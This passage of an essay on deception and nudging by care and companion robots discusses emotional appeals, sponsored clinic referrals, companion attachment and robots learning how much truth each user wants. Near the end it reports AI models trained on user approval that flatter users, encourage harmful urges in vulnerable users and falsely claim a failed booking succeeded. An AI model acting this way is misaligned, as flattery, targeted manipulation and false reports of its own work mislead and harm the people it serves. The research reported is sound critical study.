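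Being open about a method does not always make it acceptable. Popular Science reports that participants in Saunderson's experiments knew that the robot had no feelings, yet its emotional appeals still influenced them. If Henry knows that the robot's sadness is fake but feels guilty anyway, the robot is no longer deceiving him, but it is still pressuring him.

*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) would allow such appeals in rare cases. Its example is a robot that urges a chemotherapy patient to take the medication by saying, "I'll be very upset if you don't." The robot would first have to get the user's consent in a conversation where it explains its aims, its methods and the risks, with examples. This is much better than a clause in a user agreement. But chemotherapy is a poor example, because a patient may have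 good reasons to stop a treatment that makes them miserable, and guilt about a robot should not keep them on it.

### Steering Henry to the maker's partner

Suppose Henry mentions his dizziness and the robot says, "I'll book you in at the Park Clinic tomorrow at ten, unless you'd rather not." This is the same kind of default as the tray, and it gets him to a doctor. But it also lets the robot's maker favour a clinic that pays it, which is the risk that worries Indurkhya.

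A robot's maker could earn a lot from a suggestion that looks like a kindness. Suppose 10,000 owners a year ask their robots to suggest a clinic, and three clinics are equally good. If the owners chose evenly, each clinic would see about 3,333 of them. If the robots all suggest the same clinic, 70% of owners accept, and the rest spread themselves evenly across the three, that clinic sees 8,000. At an invented fee of €20 per patient, the maker earns €160,000 a year.

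The clinics may not stay equally good, and the maker would have the same incentive to recommend one that was slightly worse. Hashemian, Couto and colleagues (2020) found that a robot could persuade people to choose a less desirable option by offering rewards or imposing punishments. In the commentary *Danger! This robot may be trying to manipulate you* (2021), James Young warns that a humanlike design can make robots "dangerously persuasive".

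Disclosing the fee would help, but probably not enough. If people follow a default even when they know about it, many will follow a sponsored one too. Changing the default would be safer. The robot should offer to ring Henry's current doctor. If he has none, it could list suitable clinics in random order, with distances and waiting times, and the maker should take no payment for the referral. The same applies if the robot suggests a pharmacy or a brand of pill.

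### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, has two prohibitions that could cover Henry's robot. One covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and the other covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both apply only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban on manipulative techniques also requires that the system appreciably impair the person's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. A company can break either rule without intending the distortion, because the Act covers a system's effects as well as its objectives. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual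 turnover, whichever is higher.

An open reminder or a pill on a tray falls well outside these prohibitions because Henry knows what the robot is doing, can refuse, and is more likely to benefit than be harmed. His age could make a nudge unlawful only if the robot exploited a vulnerability linked to it. Under the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation, the prohibitions should not affect lawful medical treatment that meets proper medical standards.

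The emotional appeal is harder to classify. Babel and colleagues think that systems which claim emotions may already be prohibited, and "I would be sad" could well count as a deceptive technique. But Article 5 also requires significant harm, so a robot could probably still say this to get Henry to take a pill he needs. The case would be different if the robot guilted him into taking the pill on evenings when he was dizzy and he broke a hip. Steering him to a partner clinic could also count as significantly harmful if it delayed treatment he needed or cost him a lot of money. An ordinary referral fee probably would not, so Article 5 leaves most commercial steering to consumer and health-care law.

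A technical standard could fill some of this gap. In 2017, the engineering association IEEE began work on P7008, a standard for ethically driven nudging by robots and other autonomous systems, but it had not published the standard by 2024. The project defines nudges as open or hidden suggestions or manipulations designed to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. This is much broader than Thaler and Sunstein's definition and could include the robot's claim to be sad, and perhaps even its threat to ring Henry's daughter. A broad scope is useful if the standard also specifies which of these methods a robot may use. Otherwise, a manufacturer could call the threat a nudge and make it sound as harmless as a pill on a tray.

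## Companion robots that people treat as if they were alive

Henry's robot claimed to be sad so that he would take a pill, but many companion robots display feelings simply to be good company. Paro, the robot seal, cannot lie because it makes no statements, but a care-home resident who strokes it and tells it about her day is treating it as a creature that might care about her.

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote Eliza, a text-only chatbot, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the mid-1960s. It looked for keywords in what people typed and fitted them into ready-made replies, so it might ask a user who mentioned her mother to say more about her family. People's attachment to it shocked Weizenbaum. Even his secretary, who knew it was only a program, spent a lot of time chatting with it.

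Indurkhya calls this self-deception and thinks a social robot may sometimes encourage it. The name is misleading, because someone who knows she is talking to a robot, and believes nothing false about it, has not deceived herself.

### Playing, reacting and believing

Suppose Edith, who is 81 and lives alone, has a robot cat that talks. She might be in any of three states of mind when she treats it as alive.

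| State | What Edith believes | What she might do | What a reminder that it is a machine would change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make-believe | It is a machine | Wish it good night because she enjoys the ritual | Nothing, though it may spoil the mood |
| Automatic response | It is a machine | Feel guilty when she switches it off | Very little |
| Comforting false belief | It loves her | Refuse a holiday so that it won't be lonely | Her plans, if she accepts it |

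Indurkhya's definition fits make-believe, since Edith knows the cat is a robot and chooses to play. The second state is neither make-believe nor self-deception, because she believes nothing false but doesn't choose to feel guilty. Only the third state is self-deception in the philosophers' sense.

Sætra calls that second state partial deception. The person knows that the robot is a machine but cannot help reacting to it as if it were real. He compares this to the way people behave better in front of a poster with a pair of eyes on it. He calls it full deception when someone believes that the robot is a person, an animal or something else other than a robot. A resident with dementia who thinks Paro is a live seal is fully deceived, and so was the mother in Shandong who mistook a copy for her son. Sætra denies that partial deception is merely self-deception, because people do not choose their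 subconscious responses.

His two categories leave out Edith's false belief. She may know that the cat is a machine and still believe, wrongly, that it loves her. "Partial deception" is also an odd name for a reaction that involves no false belief. If a designer makes the cat whimper so that owners feel bad about switching it off, the complaint is that he is exploiting a reflex, which is closer to pressure than to deceit.

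The moral judgment depends on which state Edith is in. If she is playing, she has no false belief to correct, and a robot that joins in does her no wrong. If she is reacting automatically, what matters is how somebody uses the reaction. If she believes that the cat loves her, she will base decisions on something false, and whoever encouraged the belief shares responsibility for them. She can also drift from one state to another. A joke on the first evening may become a half-belief after a year, without her ever deciding to believe it.

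### Whether the comfort is worth having

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known case against robot companions after Sony launched AIBO, a robot dog with six programmed "emotions". The company's promotional material called it "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Sparrow (2002), in *The March of the Robot Dogs*, argues in four steps:

1. Company is valuable because of who provides it. A real dog shares experiences with its owner, may be fond of her, and has needs that allow her to be kind to it. A robot has no experiences and can only imitate this.
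2. To get a similar benefit from a robot, the owner must therefore mistake it, consciously or not, for something that feels.
3. People have a duty to themselves to see the world accurately. The duty is weak, but it rules out spending time and affection on a relationship that is in fact worthless.
4. Designers who intend this delusion, or can foresee it, wrong the people who fall into it. Sparrow considers this more serious than the owner's own mistake, which may be merely foolish.

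To support the last two steps, he imagines putting elderly grandparents into a virtual reality full of parties and skiing trips while they actually lie in a drab nursing-home room. He thinks few people would find this acceptable, even if the grandparents knew about it and preferred it. He has no objection to a robot as entertainment, like a television or a spinning top. The argument would also no longer apply if somebody built a robot with a real personality.

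The second step is the weakest. Sparrow expects owners to say they know their pet is a robot, and replies that if they really love it as they would love an animal, they must subconsciously hold a mistaken belief. But readers cry over characters in novels, and it would be strange to conclude that they subconsciously believe the characters are real. Rodogno (2016), in *Social robots, fiction, and sentimentality*, draws on philosophers' work on emotional responses to fiction to reject the charge that affection for a robot pet is sentimental.

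Sparrow could answer that a robot, unlike a novel, doesn't end. The robot cat greets Edith by name every morning, whereas readers don't turn down lunch with a friend because they think Anna Karenina needs them. That is a fair reply, but it changes the argument, because the evidence of delusion is now Edith's conduct and her affection alone proves nothing. If she is fond of the cat and still goes to lunch, the comparison with fiction holds.

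The first step also goes too far, because some comforts are good whatever causes them. If a frightened man with dementia grows calm while he strokes Paro, his calm is worth having even though Paro is not fond of him. And if his illness has taken away his ability to see the world accurately, he cannot breach a duty to do so. Sparrow's criticism of designers could still apply, but it would have to be based on a harm other than the comfort itself.

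### Harm without a deceiver, and performance without an illusion

Sharkey and Sharkey look for that harm in the effects on the person and on society. Sorell and Draper disagree. They hold that a robot deceives only if somebody intentionally creates a false belief, and that Paro does not deceive because it comforts people who know that it is not a seal. Sharkey and Sharkey reply that some care homes give ordinary toy dolls to people with dementia, many of whom come to believe that the doll is a real baby. They try to feed it, and some are prepared to give up their own beds so that it can sleep. The toymakers intended none of this, but a resident who sleeps in a chair for the doll's sake is still uncomfortable.

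The harms they fear from robots are similar. An owner may neglect her friends for the robot, worry about it, follow its bad advice, or tell it secrets that its maker can use. A company could exploit the bond to sell her things. Her family may also visit less because they think the robot is meeting her need for company. In that case, Edith could know exactly what the cat is and still suffer from her son's false belief.

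Because Sharkey and Sharkey judge deception by its effects, they have no ground for calling Edith's false belief wrong if it makes her happy and harms nobody, whereas Sparrow does. They could reply that such cases are rarer than they seem, since the neglected friendships and missed visits come later than the comfort. But much of this is prediction. They acknowledge that there is little clear evidence about children who grow up with robot companions, partly because the decisive experiments would be unethical. They propose legislation and a way of assessing sensitive uses of robots in advance, which makes sense when the harms are plausible but unmeasured.

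Coeckelbergh (2018) doubts that "deception" is the right word. He starts from the software designer Bruce Tognazzini, who compared interfaces to stage magic. A magician plays a character with supernatural powers but doesn't claim to have them outside the theatre, and Tognazzini thought designers should be equally honest about computers. Coeckelbergh goes further and argues that designer, robot and user put on a single performance together, rather than a false show with a real world behind it. He asks whether that performance is good for the people in it. In his view, users share responsibility for the performance because they help to create it.

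This describes Edith's good-night ritual well. She supplies most of the pretence herself, and it would be patronising to treat her as a victim. Sharkey and Sharkey object that the comparison with a magic show suits people who know about robots better than it suits young children or people with cognitive impairments, who may not realise that they are watching a trick. A magic show also ends after an evening, whereas a companion robot stays in the person's home.

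Coeckelbergh can accept much of this. He holds designers responsible for what their machines do to people's lives, and he asks whether it is good to involve older people with limited cognitive abilities in a performance of care. He counts the company that wants the user's data among the performers, and he notes that robots on the market intentionally hide their tricks. But he cannot easily drop the question of truth. The woman who gives up her bed for a doll may put on much the same performance as the woman who plays with one, but she is worse off because she doesn't know it is a performance.

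### How attached people become

Experiments can partly test whether Paro's benefits depend on an illusion. Wendy Moyle and colleagues (2017), in *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, divided 415 residents of Australian care homes into three groups. One group spent 15 minutes with Paro three times a week for ten weeks, a second had the same seal with its robotic functions switched off, and the third had their usual care. On video, residents with the working seal looked at it and talked to it more than residents with the inactive one did. The working seal also did better than usual care on pleasure and agitation, but not clearly better than the inactive seal. A standard questionnaire on agitation showed no difference between the groups.

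So the signs of life held people's attention, but much of the comfort may have come from having something soft to hold. That counts against Sparrow's claim that the main benefits require a delusion, and it weakens the case for making the illusion stronger. If a resident asks a nurse whether Paro is alive, the nurse can say, "It's a robot seal. Would you like to hold it?" and has little reason to fear that the truth will ruin the therapy. Nobody needs to correct a resident who never asks and is content, unless she starts, for example, saving her dinner for the robot.

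Talking robots may create stronger bonds. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) reports a study of 14 people aged 61 to 90 in two English retirement villages. Over four weeks, each person had eight sessions of five to eight minutes in which a Pepper robot told them about the Seven Wonders of the World. Ten people met an expressive Pepper for half of the sessions and a neutral one for the other half, while the other four met only the neutral version. The expressive version spoke faster, raised its pitch and lifted its chin at happy moments, and did the reverse at sad ones.

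Of the 14 people, five became slightly attached to Pepper, seven moderately and two strongly. Attachment did not grow over the four weeks, and people reported feeling less affected by the robot as time went on. The robot's expressiveness made no significant difference to overall attachment or to most other ratings. Both strongly attached people were among the ten who had met the expressive robot, which would happen by chance about half the time. That group also agreed more with the statement "I have feelings for Pepper", but this was one of nine statements, so the difference may also be due to chance.

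The interviews are more revealing than the scores. When the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception, three people, including the two who were strongly attached to Pepper, said that it had been deceptive. All three found this acceptable because the robot would otherwise have seemed too much like a machine. Most of the others said they had not been deceived because they knew what Pepper was. One called it "a distraction for when you are lonely". Four people said they would miss Pepper, including two who had scored low on attachment, so the questionnaire probably does not capture everything.

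These results are reassuring about healthy older people who hear short talks on the Colossus of Rhodes, but they are weak evidence about Edith, who would live with her robot cat for years and tell it about her marriage. Van Maris and colleagues deliberately kept the emotional display mild. They also excluded two volunteers who scored low on a test of cognitive function, and such people are the most likely to mistake a display for a feeling.

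Some people become much more attached than this. In 2023, the company behind Replika, a companion chatbot, removed its ability to hold erotic conversations. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) reports that the outcry was so severe that the company posted information about suicide prevention. It later restored the feature for people whose "relationship" had begun before the change. The episode doesn't show how common such dependence is, because users who didn't mind the change had no reason to protest. But Replika's users knew it was a chatbot, and this didn't protect them from grief when the company suddenly changed it.

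Indurkhya thinks therapy should gradually wean people off whatever supports them. A company that charges a monthly fee has the opposite incentive. One test of a companion robot would be whether Edith calls her friends more or less often after six months with it. Its maker would see the minutes she spends with it each day as success in either case.

### Whether people want the pretence

A machine may sometimes be more useful if it pretends to have feelings or tastes. Esposito and colleagues describe Winkle's exercise robots, which got people to do more repetitions while claiming to be excited or to share their tastes. But this could have worked even if nobody believed the claims. People may respond to a cheerful coach as automatically as they respond to a smile. If so, a robot could probably keep the cheerful voice and drop the false statements.

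Other evidence suggests that a companion can seem too human. Asian Scientist's *Older Adults Prefer AI Companions That Don't Pretend To Be Human* (2026) reports a study by the Singapore University of Technology and Design, published in *Innovation in Aging*. In the study, 140 people aged 60 to 89 talked with Ami Chat, a chatbot with a cartoon avatar of a warm-hearted Singaporean woman, and then said whether they would use such a chatbot in daily life. Those who found it more human-like were less inclined to use it. Yow Wei Quin, who led the study, concluded that a chatbot can be good company without posing as a person, and that users may prefer one that doesn't pose as a person.

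The headline goes beyond what the study found. All the participants used the same chatbot, so none of them chose between one that pretended and one that did not. People who disliked the idea of a chatbot may have been the ones who noticed its human features. Participants were also keener on Ami Chat if its responses felt genuine and if talking to it resembled talking to a friend. A designer could take this as advice to avoid a human face but make the friendship as convincing as possible, which would not correct Edith's false belief. People who rated their health as worse were more inclined to use the chatbot, a pattern linked mainly to lower satisfaction with life. The people keenest to use it may therefore be those whom a mistaken belief about its feelings would harm most.

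### Why telling people may not be enough

Berzuk and colleagues argue that labelling a social robot is not enough to secure informed consent. People's responses to faces, movement and attention may be rooted in biology, and they can persist in someone who knows how the machine works. A robot's physical presence seems to strengthen these responses, since people feel more sympathy for a robot that appears distressed than for a character on a screen. Robots have also used such responses to get things from people. In one experiment, a robot got people to share intimate information by first telling them made-up secrets about itself.

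Berzuk and colleagues point out that friendship normally makes both sides vulnerable. If Edith tells a neighbour something embarrassing, the neighbour may reveal something in return, which gives them both a reason to be discreet. The robot cat isn't vulnerable in this way, and it may appear moved by what she says while its maker stores every word.

Still, people can consent to something that will provoke an involuntary response. They buy tickets for films that they know will make them cry. They can consent because they know roughly how the film will affect them, and because nobody will take financial advantage of them while they are crying. A companion robot could meet a similar standard if its maker explained beforehand that owners often grow attached, and promised not to use the attachment to sell anything or to delay a cancellation. The promise would protect Edith better than the explanation,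 since it would still help if knowing about the attachment didn't change how she felt.

Babel and colleagues propose four levels for the human qualities that a machine claims. The remarks in this table are adapted to Edith's cat.

| Level | What the machine claims | Example | When it might be acceptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Nothing human | It beeps when its battery is low | Cleaning and delivery robots |
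| 1 | Human features, with reminders that it is a machine | "I'm just a robot, but I've kept your place in the book." | Most uses |
| 2 | Aims of its own, with no reminder | "I want us to finish this chapter." | Coaching and children's learning, with a good reason |
| 3 | Feelings and a lasting self | "I missed you." | Rare emergencies |

Their example of an emergency is a robot that tells someone on a ledge, "I will miss you if you die." By that standard, a companion that routinely tells a lonely woman it missed her is using a measure meant for saving lives. The levels are useful because a designer has to justify each step up. But they classify what a machine claims, which can differ from what Edith thinks or feels. Owners name robot vacuum cleaners, which are at level 0, while someone openly playing a game may hear a level 3 remark and believe none of it.

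Disclosure laws deal mainly with what Sætra calls full deception. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, which applies from 2 August 2026, requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn, by the first interaction at the latest, that they are dealing with AI. The duty does not apply if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person in the circumstances. It will usually be obvious with a plastic cat, but a maker that sells to people with dementia should not assume so.

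California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that converse in a human-like way, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over many conversations, so a talking robot could fall under it. The operator must clearly disclose that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might otherwise think it was human. When the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also, by default, repeat this reminder and suggest a break at least every three hours. The law also requires a protocol for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, which is useful for people whom a notice would not help.

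Neither notice would tell Edith anything new, because she already knows that the cat is a machine, just as Weizenbaum's secretary knew that Eliza was a program. A notice saying that the cat does not have the feelings it displays would be more useful, but it too may change what people believe without changing how they react. Babel and colleagues cite research that casts doubt on whether a robot can work well as a tutor or companion if it keeps admitting that it lacks agency. The findings from the retirement villages are more hopeful, since most people there described Pepper as a machine and nine of the 14 wanted to use it every day.

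### "Do you love me?"

One evening, Edith asks the robot cat whether it loves her. "Yes, very much" would be false, because the cat's makers built it to produce affectionate sentences and gave it nothing they could honestly call love. If she means the question seriously, that answer would be a lie, and she might act on it by refusing a hospital bed or leaving money for the cat's upkeep. People also seem to be less forgiving when a robot lies about itself, as they were with the shop robot that pretended to be sore.

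Danaher might defend answering yes, provided the cat's loving behaviour is consistent and complete. That condition would be hard for current products to meet. If the cat's affection stops when her subscription lapses, or changes with a software update, she has good evidence that it did not love her.

The robot could evade the question by saying "You know I'm always waiting for you." This avoids the word, but Edith will take it as a yes, so it misleads her about the same thing. "No. I am a machine and I feel nothing" is true and might suit an engineer, but Edith may feel foolish for having asked.

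The cat could say instead, "I'm a robot, Edith, so I can't feel love. But I can keep you company. Has it been a lonely evening?" This tells her the truth once, without a lecture, and responds to what may have prompted her question. If she says yes, the cat can offer to ring her sister. It should not add that it will always be there for her, because that depends on a company that may close or withdraw the product.

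Honesty can make a companion more believable. Indurkhya describes a scene in Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), in which a man asks the AI he loves how many others she is in love with. She hesitates and says 641. The answer hurts him, but he believes her when he later asks whether she is talking to anyone else at that moment and she says no.

Edith may have been playing all along. If she laughs and says, "I know that, you silly thing. Say it anyway," the cat can say it loves her without deceiving her, because she has made clear that she won't take it literally. They can then repeat the line every night. The cat should stop pretending as soon as something depends on the pretence. If Edith says she can't go into hospital because the cat would miss her, it should tell her that it won't miss her, that it can sit switched off for a month without harm, and that she should go.

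## A robot that learns how much truth each user wants

Edith's robot cat could play along because she told it that she was playing. Few users will say so clearly how much truth they want. Indurkhya proposes that robots learn each user's "personal preferences and idiosyncrasies" in morally ambiguous situations, but he gives no method. Such a robot would in effect set the weights in the politeness formula separately for each person, and those weights would depend heavily on what it learned from.

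Suppose that Ruth, who is 74, has just bought a home robot. It has at least four things to find out.

| Matter | What the robot needs to learn | What could change the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grave news | Who should tell her, how soon and in how much detail | Whether she is alone, and how quickly she has to act |
| Trivial facts | Whether she wants to hear about a neighbour's rude remark | A bad day, or a neighbour who keeps doing it |
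| Feedback | Whether she wants the figures or some encouragement first | Frustration, or a mistake that could hurt her |
| Reminders | How often and how bluntly to remind her | Visitors in the room, or a dose she can't safely miss |

Ruth's answer on one of these matters is weak evidence about the rest. She may want blunt criticism of her piano playing but still want her doctor, not a machine, to explain a scan. Some people do expect robots to notice such differences. In *Knowledge-Based Design Requirements for Generative Social Robots in Higher Education* (2026), four students and a lecturer wanted a teaching robot to consider how each student deals with criticism and affirmation.

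If each of the four matters can arise in three moods and at two levels of stakes, the robot faces 24 situations. It may be able to practise on trivial facts several times a day, but grave news might come once in five years, and the robot has to handle it properly the first time.

### Working out when to ask

Suppose the robot has bad news for Ruth. It estimates a 60% chance that she wants plain facts and a 40% chance that she would rather be spared. It can tell her, withhold the news, or ask what she wants and do that. Asking carries a 2-point penalty because it is awkward and slow. The numbers are invented, but withholding news from someone who wants it gets the worst score because she loses the chance to act on it.

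| Action | If she wants plain facts (60%) | If she wants to be spared (40%) | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tell | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| Withhold | −20 | 8 | −8.8 |
| Ask, then follow her answer | 10 − 2 = 8 | 8 − 2 = 6 | 7.2 |

So the robot asks. If Ruth says "tell me straight", it can use her reply to predict what she will want next time. Suppose that people who want plain facts give this reply 80% of the time, and people who want to be spared give it 20% of the time, perhaps out of bravado. By Bayes' rule, the chance that Ruth wants plain facts rises to

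(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 86%

Asking is still slightly better (7.7 against 7.1 for telling). If she gives the same reply a second time, the chance that she wants the facts rises to 96%. Telling her is then worth 9.2 and asking 7.9, so the robot can stop asking. With these numbers, it should tell her without asking once the chance passes 89%, but withhold news without asking only if the chance is below 7%.

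The value of 7.2 is based on Ruth's answer showing exactly what she wants, while the update allows for misleading answers. If the robot used the 80% and 20% figures throughout, asking and then doing as she says would be worth only about 2.2 at the start, barely more than telling her outright.

Or her answers may vary because her wishes do. She might usually want plain facts but prefer to be spared them one evening in five. Then even a robot that was certain of her usual preference would do better by asking (7.6) than by telling (6), so it should never stop asking. How soon a robot can stop asking therefore depends on how stable the user's wishes are.

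A more serious flaw is that if the robot asks "Do you want to know?" only when a result is bad, the question reveals the news, like Carla's deferrals. Someone who wanted to be spared then gets −10 instead of 8, and the value of asking falls to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) − 2 = 0, so telling the user outright would be better.

The robot therefore has to ask a general question before it has any news, such as "If I ever receive something serious about your health, how would you like to hear it?" It could ask this on the day Ruth sets it up and again every January, whether or not she is waiting for a result, so that the timing reveals nothing. She may feel differently when the news is real, so she must be able to change her answer at any time.

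### Learning from ethicists and surveys

Before it knows anything about Ruth, the robot needs some idea of which replies are acceptable at all. Anderson and Anderson (2014), in *GenEth*, describe software that derives ethical rules from ethicists' verdicts on particular cases. (Michael Anderson is a computer scientist and Susan Leigh Anderson is a philosopher.)

An ethicist gives the program a dilemma with two possible actions, names the morally relevant features, and scores how far each action satisfies or violates the duty attached to each feature. In one example, the road ahead is clear but the driver keeps drifting out of the lane, and the car can either take control or leave the driver alone. Taking control scores 1 for staying in the lane and −1 for respecting the driver's autonomy. Leaving the driver alone scores −1 for the lane and 1 for autonomy. The ethicist prefers taking control,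 so the program subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's and stores the case as +2 for the lane and −2 for autonomy.

The program begins with a rule that approves every choice. It then raises the minimum scores in the rule until the rule rejects all the wrong choices and still approves all the right ones. If a single set of minimums cannot do both, the program adds an alternative condition. The finished rule is short enough to read, and the program can trace each decision back to the cases behind it. If an ethicist judges two cases differently although their scores are identical, the program detects the contradiction, and the ethicist has to add a feature or score the cases more finely. The same method could be useful with Ruth. If she was glad when the robot told her one blood result at once but angry when it did the same with another, the robot should look for a difference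 between the two occasions, such as a visitor in the room.

Anderson and Anderson also derived rules for medication reminders, where a robot has to weigh a patient's refusal against the harm of a missed dose. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how the system later controlled a simulated Nao robot that chose among six actions, such as charging itself, reminding a patient and notifying an overseer. *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024) simulates a variation in which a resident puts off a reminder once and then acknowledges it, but the robot detects that she has not taken the medicine. The resident may be misleading the robot, which could remind her again and still leave the choice to her.

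To test their rules, Anderson and Anderson asked five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions. The ethicists agreed with the system in 123 of 140 answers, or 88%. This figure is somewhat generous. One ethicist worked on the project and agreed every time, and without that person the figure is 85%. Also, 60% of the questions came from cases the program had learned from. The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health worker should try again to change a patient's mind about treatment, which is the topic closest to Karen's cancer result.

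Anderson and Anderson hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. That would exclude much of what Indurkhya wants a robot to learn, since the ethics of kind lies is a standard example of such disagreement. In their contribution to *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (2019), they consider a patient who asks a care robot for a fourth glass of wine. If the doctor has told the robot to report heavy drinking, it should contact the doctor and refuse the wine. This is fair to the patient only if he knew about the arrangement and had agreed to it, as with Henry and the calls to his daughter.

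Surveys can show when people accept deception. In *Toward Ethical Robotic Behavior in Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Chen, Surendran and colleagues (2022) asked 100 lay people and 22 ethics experts whether deception was acceptable when teaching an older adult to sort pills and when playing Connect Four with a child. The lay people gave their own opinions, while the experts answered according to each of five ethical theories and could say they were uncertain.

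When the adult and the child had each made one mistake and were frustrated, answers about the two situations differed significantly under only one theory, the ethics of care (p = 0.031). When the adult had sorted half the pills wrongly and the child had lost five games in a row, lay people's answers were significantly stricter about the pills, as were the answers under all five theories except social justice theory.

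The expert results depend on very few people. The test counts only experts who answered differently about the two situations, and it gives a p-value of 0.031 when six people do so, all in the same direction. Chen and colleagues also left out the uncertain answers, which made up 22% of the experts' replies about pills and 38% of those about the game. The pupils differed in age as well as in what was at stake. Still, the survey supports one rule for Ruth's robot. If she enjoys being allowed to win at cards, the robot should not conclude that she would like false praise for sorting her pills.

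### Learning from Ruth herself

Experts and surveys can help rule out bad replies, but they cannot show which of the remaining ones Ruth prefers. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways for a robot to fit its behaviour to people. In customisation, the user chooses the settings. In adaptation, the robot reacts to the situation without a model of the individual user, for example by lowering its voice in a quiet room. In personalisation, the robot builds a model of that user.

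Customisation is the most transparent because Ruth knows what she has chosen. But it takes effort and puts people who lack time, confidence or technical skill at a disadvantage. A model that the robot builds by itself saves her this effort, but she may not know what it contains. Andriella and colleagues add that people's feedback can be contradictory and change over time. They also warn that a physical robot may make personalised behaviour seem intentional or caring, which could increase trust and make people easier to influence. If Ruth's robot sits beside her and lowers its voice before telling her something disappointing, she may think it is concerned about her, even though it is only following a setting.

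Some researchers borrow methods from the recommender systems that suggest films and products. *StARS* (2026) treats choosing a socially appropriate action as a problem of estimating individual preferences, because the same action can seem helpful to one person and intrusive or unsafe to another. At a crowded party, one guest may expect a robot to serve drinks while another finds it distracting. This approach suits small, frequent choices but works badly for grave news, because Ruth cannot hear about a tumour in ten different ways and rate each one.

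It would be reasonable for Ruth to set the rules for serious news herself and for the robot to learn from her reactions how and when to speak to her about everyday matters. It could learn that she likes to hear the figure before the encouragement, or that she hates reminders during the evening news. A mistake about such preferences does little harm, and she will notice it and can correct it.

### How much her culture can tell the robot

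Indurkhya also proposes that designers study small user groups in their local contexts and build culture-specific solutions. He cites the Moral Machine experiment, in which people around the world chose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. Their choices varied between cultures, but these choices are poor evidence of how someone wants to hear a diagnosis.

The surveys of cancer patients and doctors are more relevant, but they found people divided even within a single place. In Jeddah, a robot that followed the majority on whether to withhold information at a family's request would go against the wishes of more than two in five people. Andriella and colleagues likewise object that designing for an average user can hide individual differences and reproduce biases in the data.

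A robot can still use culture for its first guess about someone new. Suppose that 40% of people in one community want plain facts, compared with 70% in another. The robot should begin with different expectations in the two places. But if the person says "tell me straight" on two occasions, the same update as before raises the chance that they want plain facts to 91% in the first community and 97% in the second, which shrinks the gap from 30 percentage points to 6.

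Local study is more useful for working out how to ask. In some families, a direct question about death may be offensive, or it may be polite to ask who else should be present. Interviews with a few local users could reveal this before the robot offends anyone, and could show whether people take "I'd rather your doctor told you" as tact or as a sign that they are dying. Care staff and residents may welcome this attention to the person, since individuality was the second most frequently mentioned value in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025).

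### What happens when approval is the reward

The easiest way for a robot to learn what Ruth likes is to watch her smiles or ask for her ratings. In reinforcement learning, a system tries different replies and becomes more likely to repeat those that score highly. If the score comes from Ruth's smiles or ratings, the robot learns to please her, and it stays honest only as long as the honest reply is also the one she likes best.

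On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

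OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before the release, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but the company released it because of the users' reactions, and later called this "the wrong call". The software developer Willison (2025) quotes OpenAI's first statement, in which the company blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback".

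A system can also learn which users to flatter. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained small language models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to a chatbot therapist about harmful urges, such as taking drugs. Only 2% of them would reward the chatbot for encouraging these urges. The model learned to recognise these users from details in their background and encouraged their urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

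In another setting, users asked an assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool failed. Users gave poor ratings when the assistant admitted this, so it learned to say the booking had gone through. When the researchers used another model to filter harmful conversations out of the training data, the assistant stopped lying but began to talk users out of booking. Adding safety training also helped only partly. Scores on standard tests of sycophancy often changed little.

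All of these users were simulated, and the vulnerable users' backgrounds often stated that they were gullible, although the results held without this label. The experiment therefore does not show how often a real product would behave this way, but it does show a basic problem with Indurkhya's proposal. A robot cannot tell from ratings alone whether a user has good reasons for wanting gentle treatment or will reward any comforting falsehood, because both kinds of user appear to prefer being spared.

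### How common flattery has become

In 2023, Indurkhya wrote that most chatbots and apps were designed to be objective, truthful and unemotional. That described his phone's step counter well, but ChatGPT had already praised Jane's "great strides" without grounds in his own exchange with it. Today's language models usually err in that direction, giving praise that isn't warranted.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of them.

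*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) is the newest survey of models, and a broader one. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading chatbots of September 2026. Each message described a decision and which way the user was leaning. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and this imbalance showed no significant trend since 2024. Such arguments can be true, so the survey measures one-sidedness more than lying.

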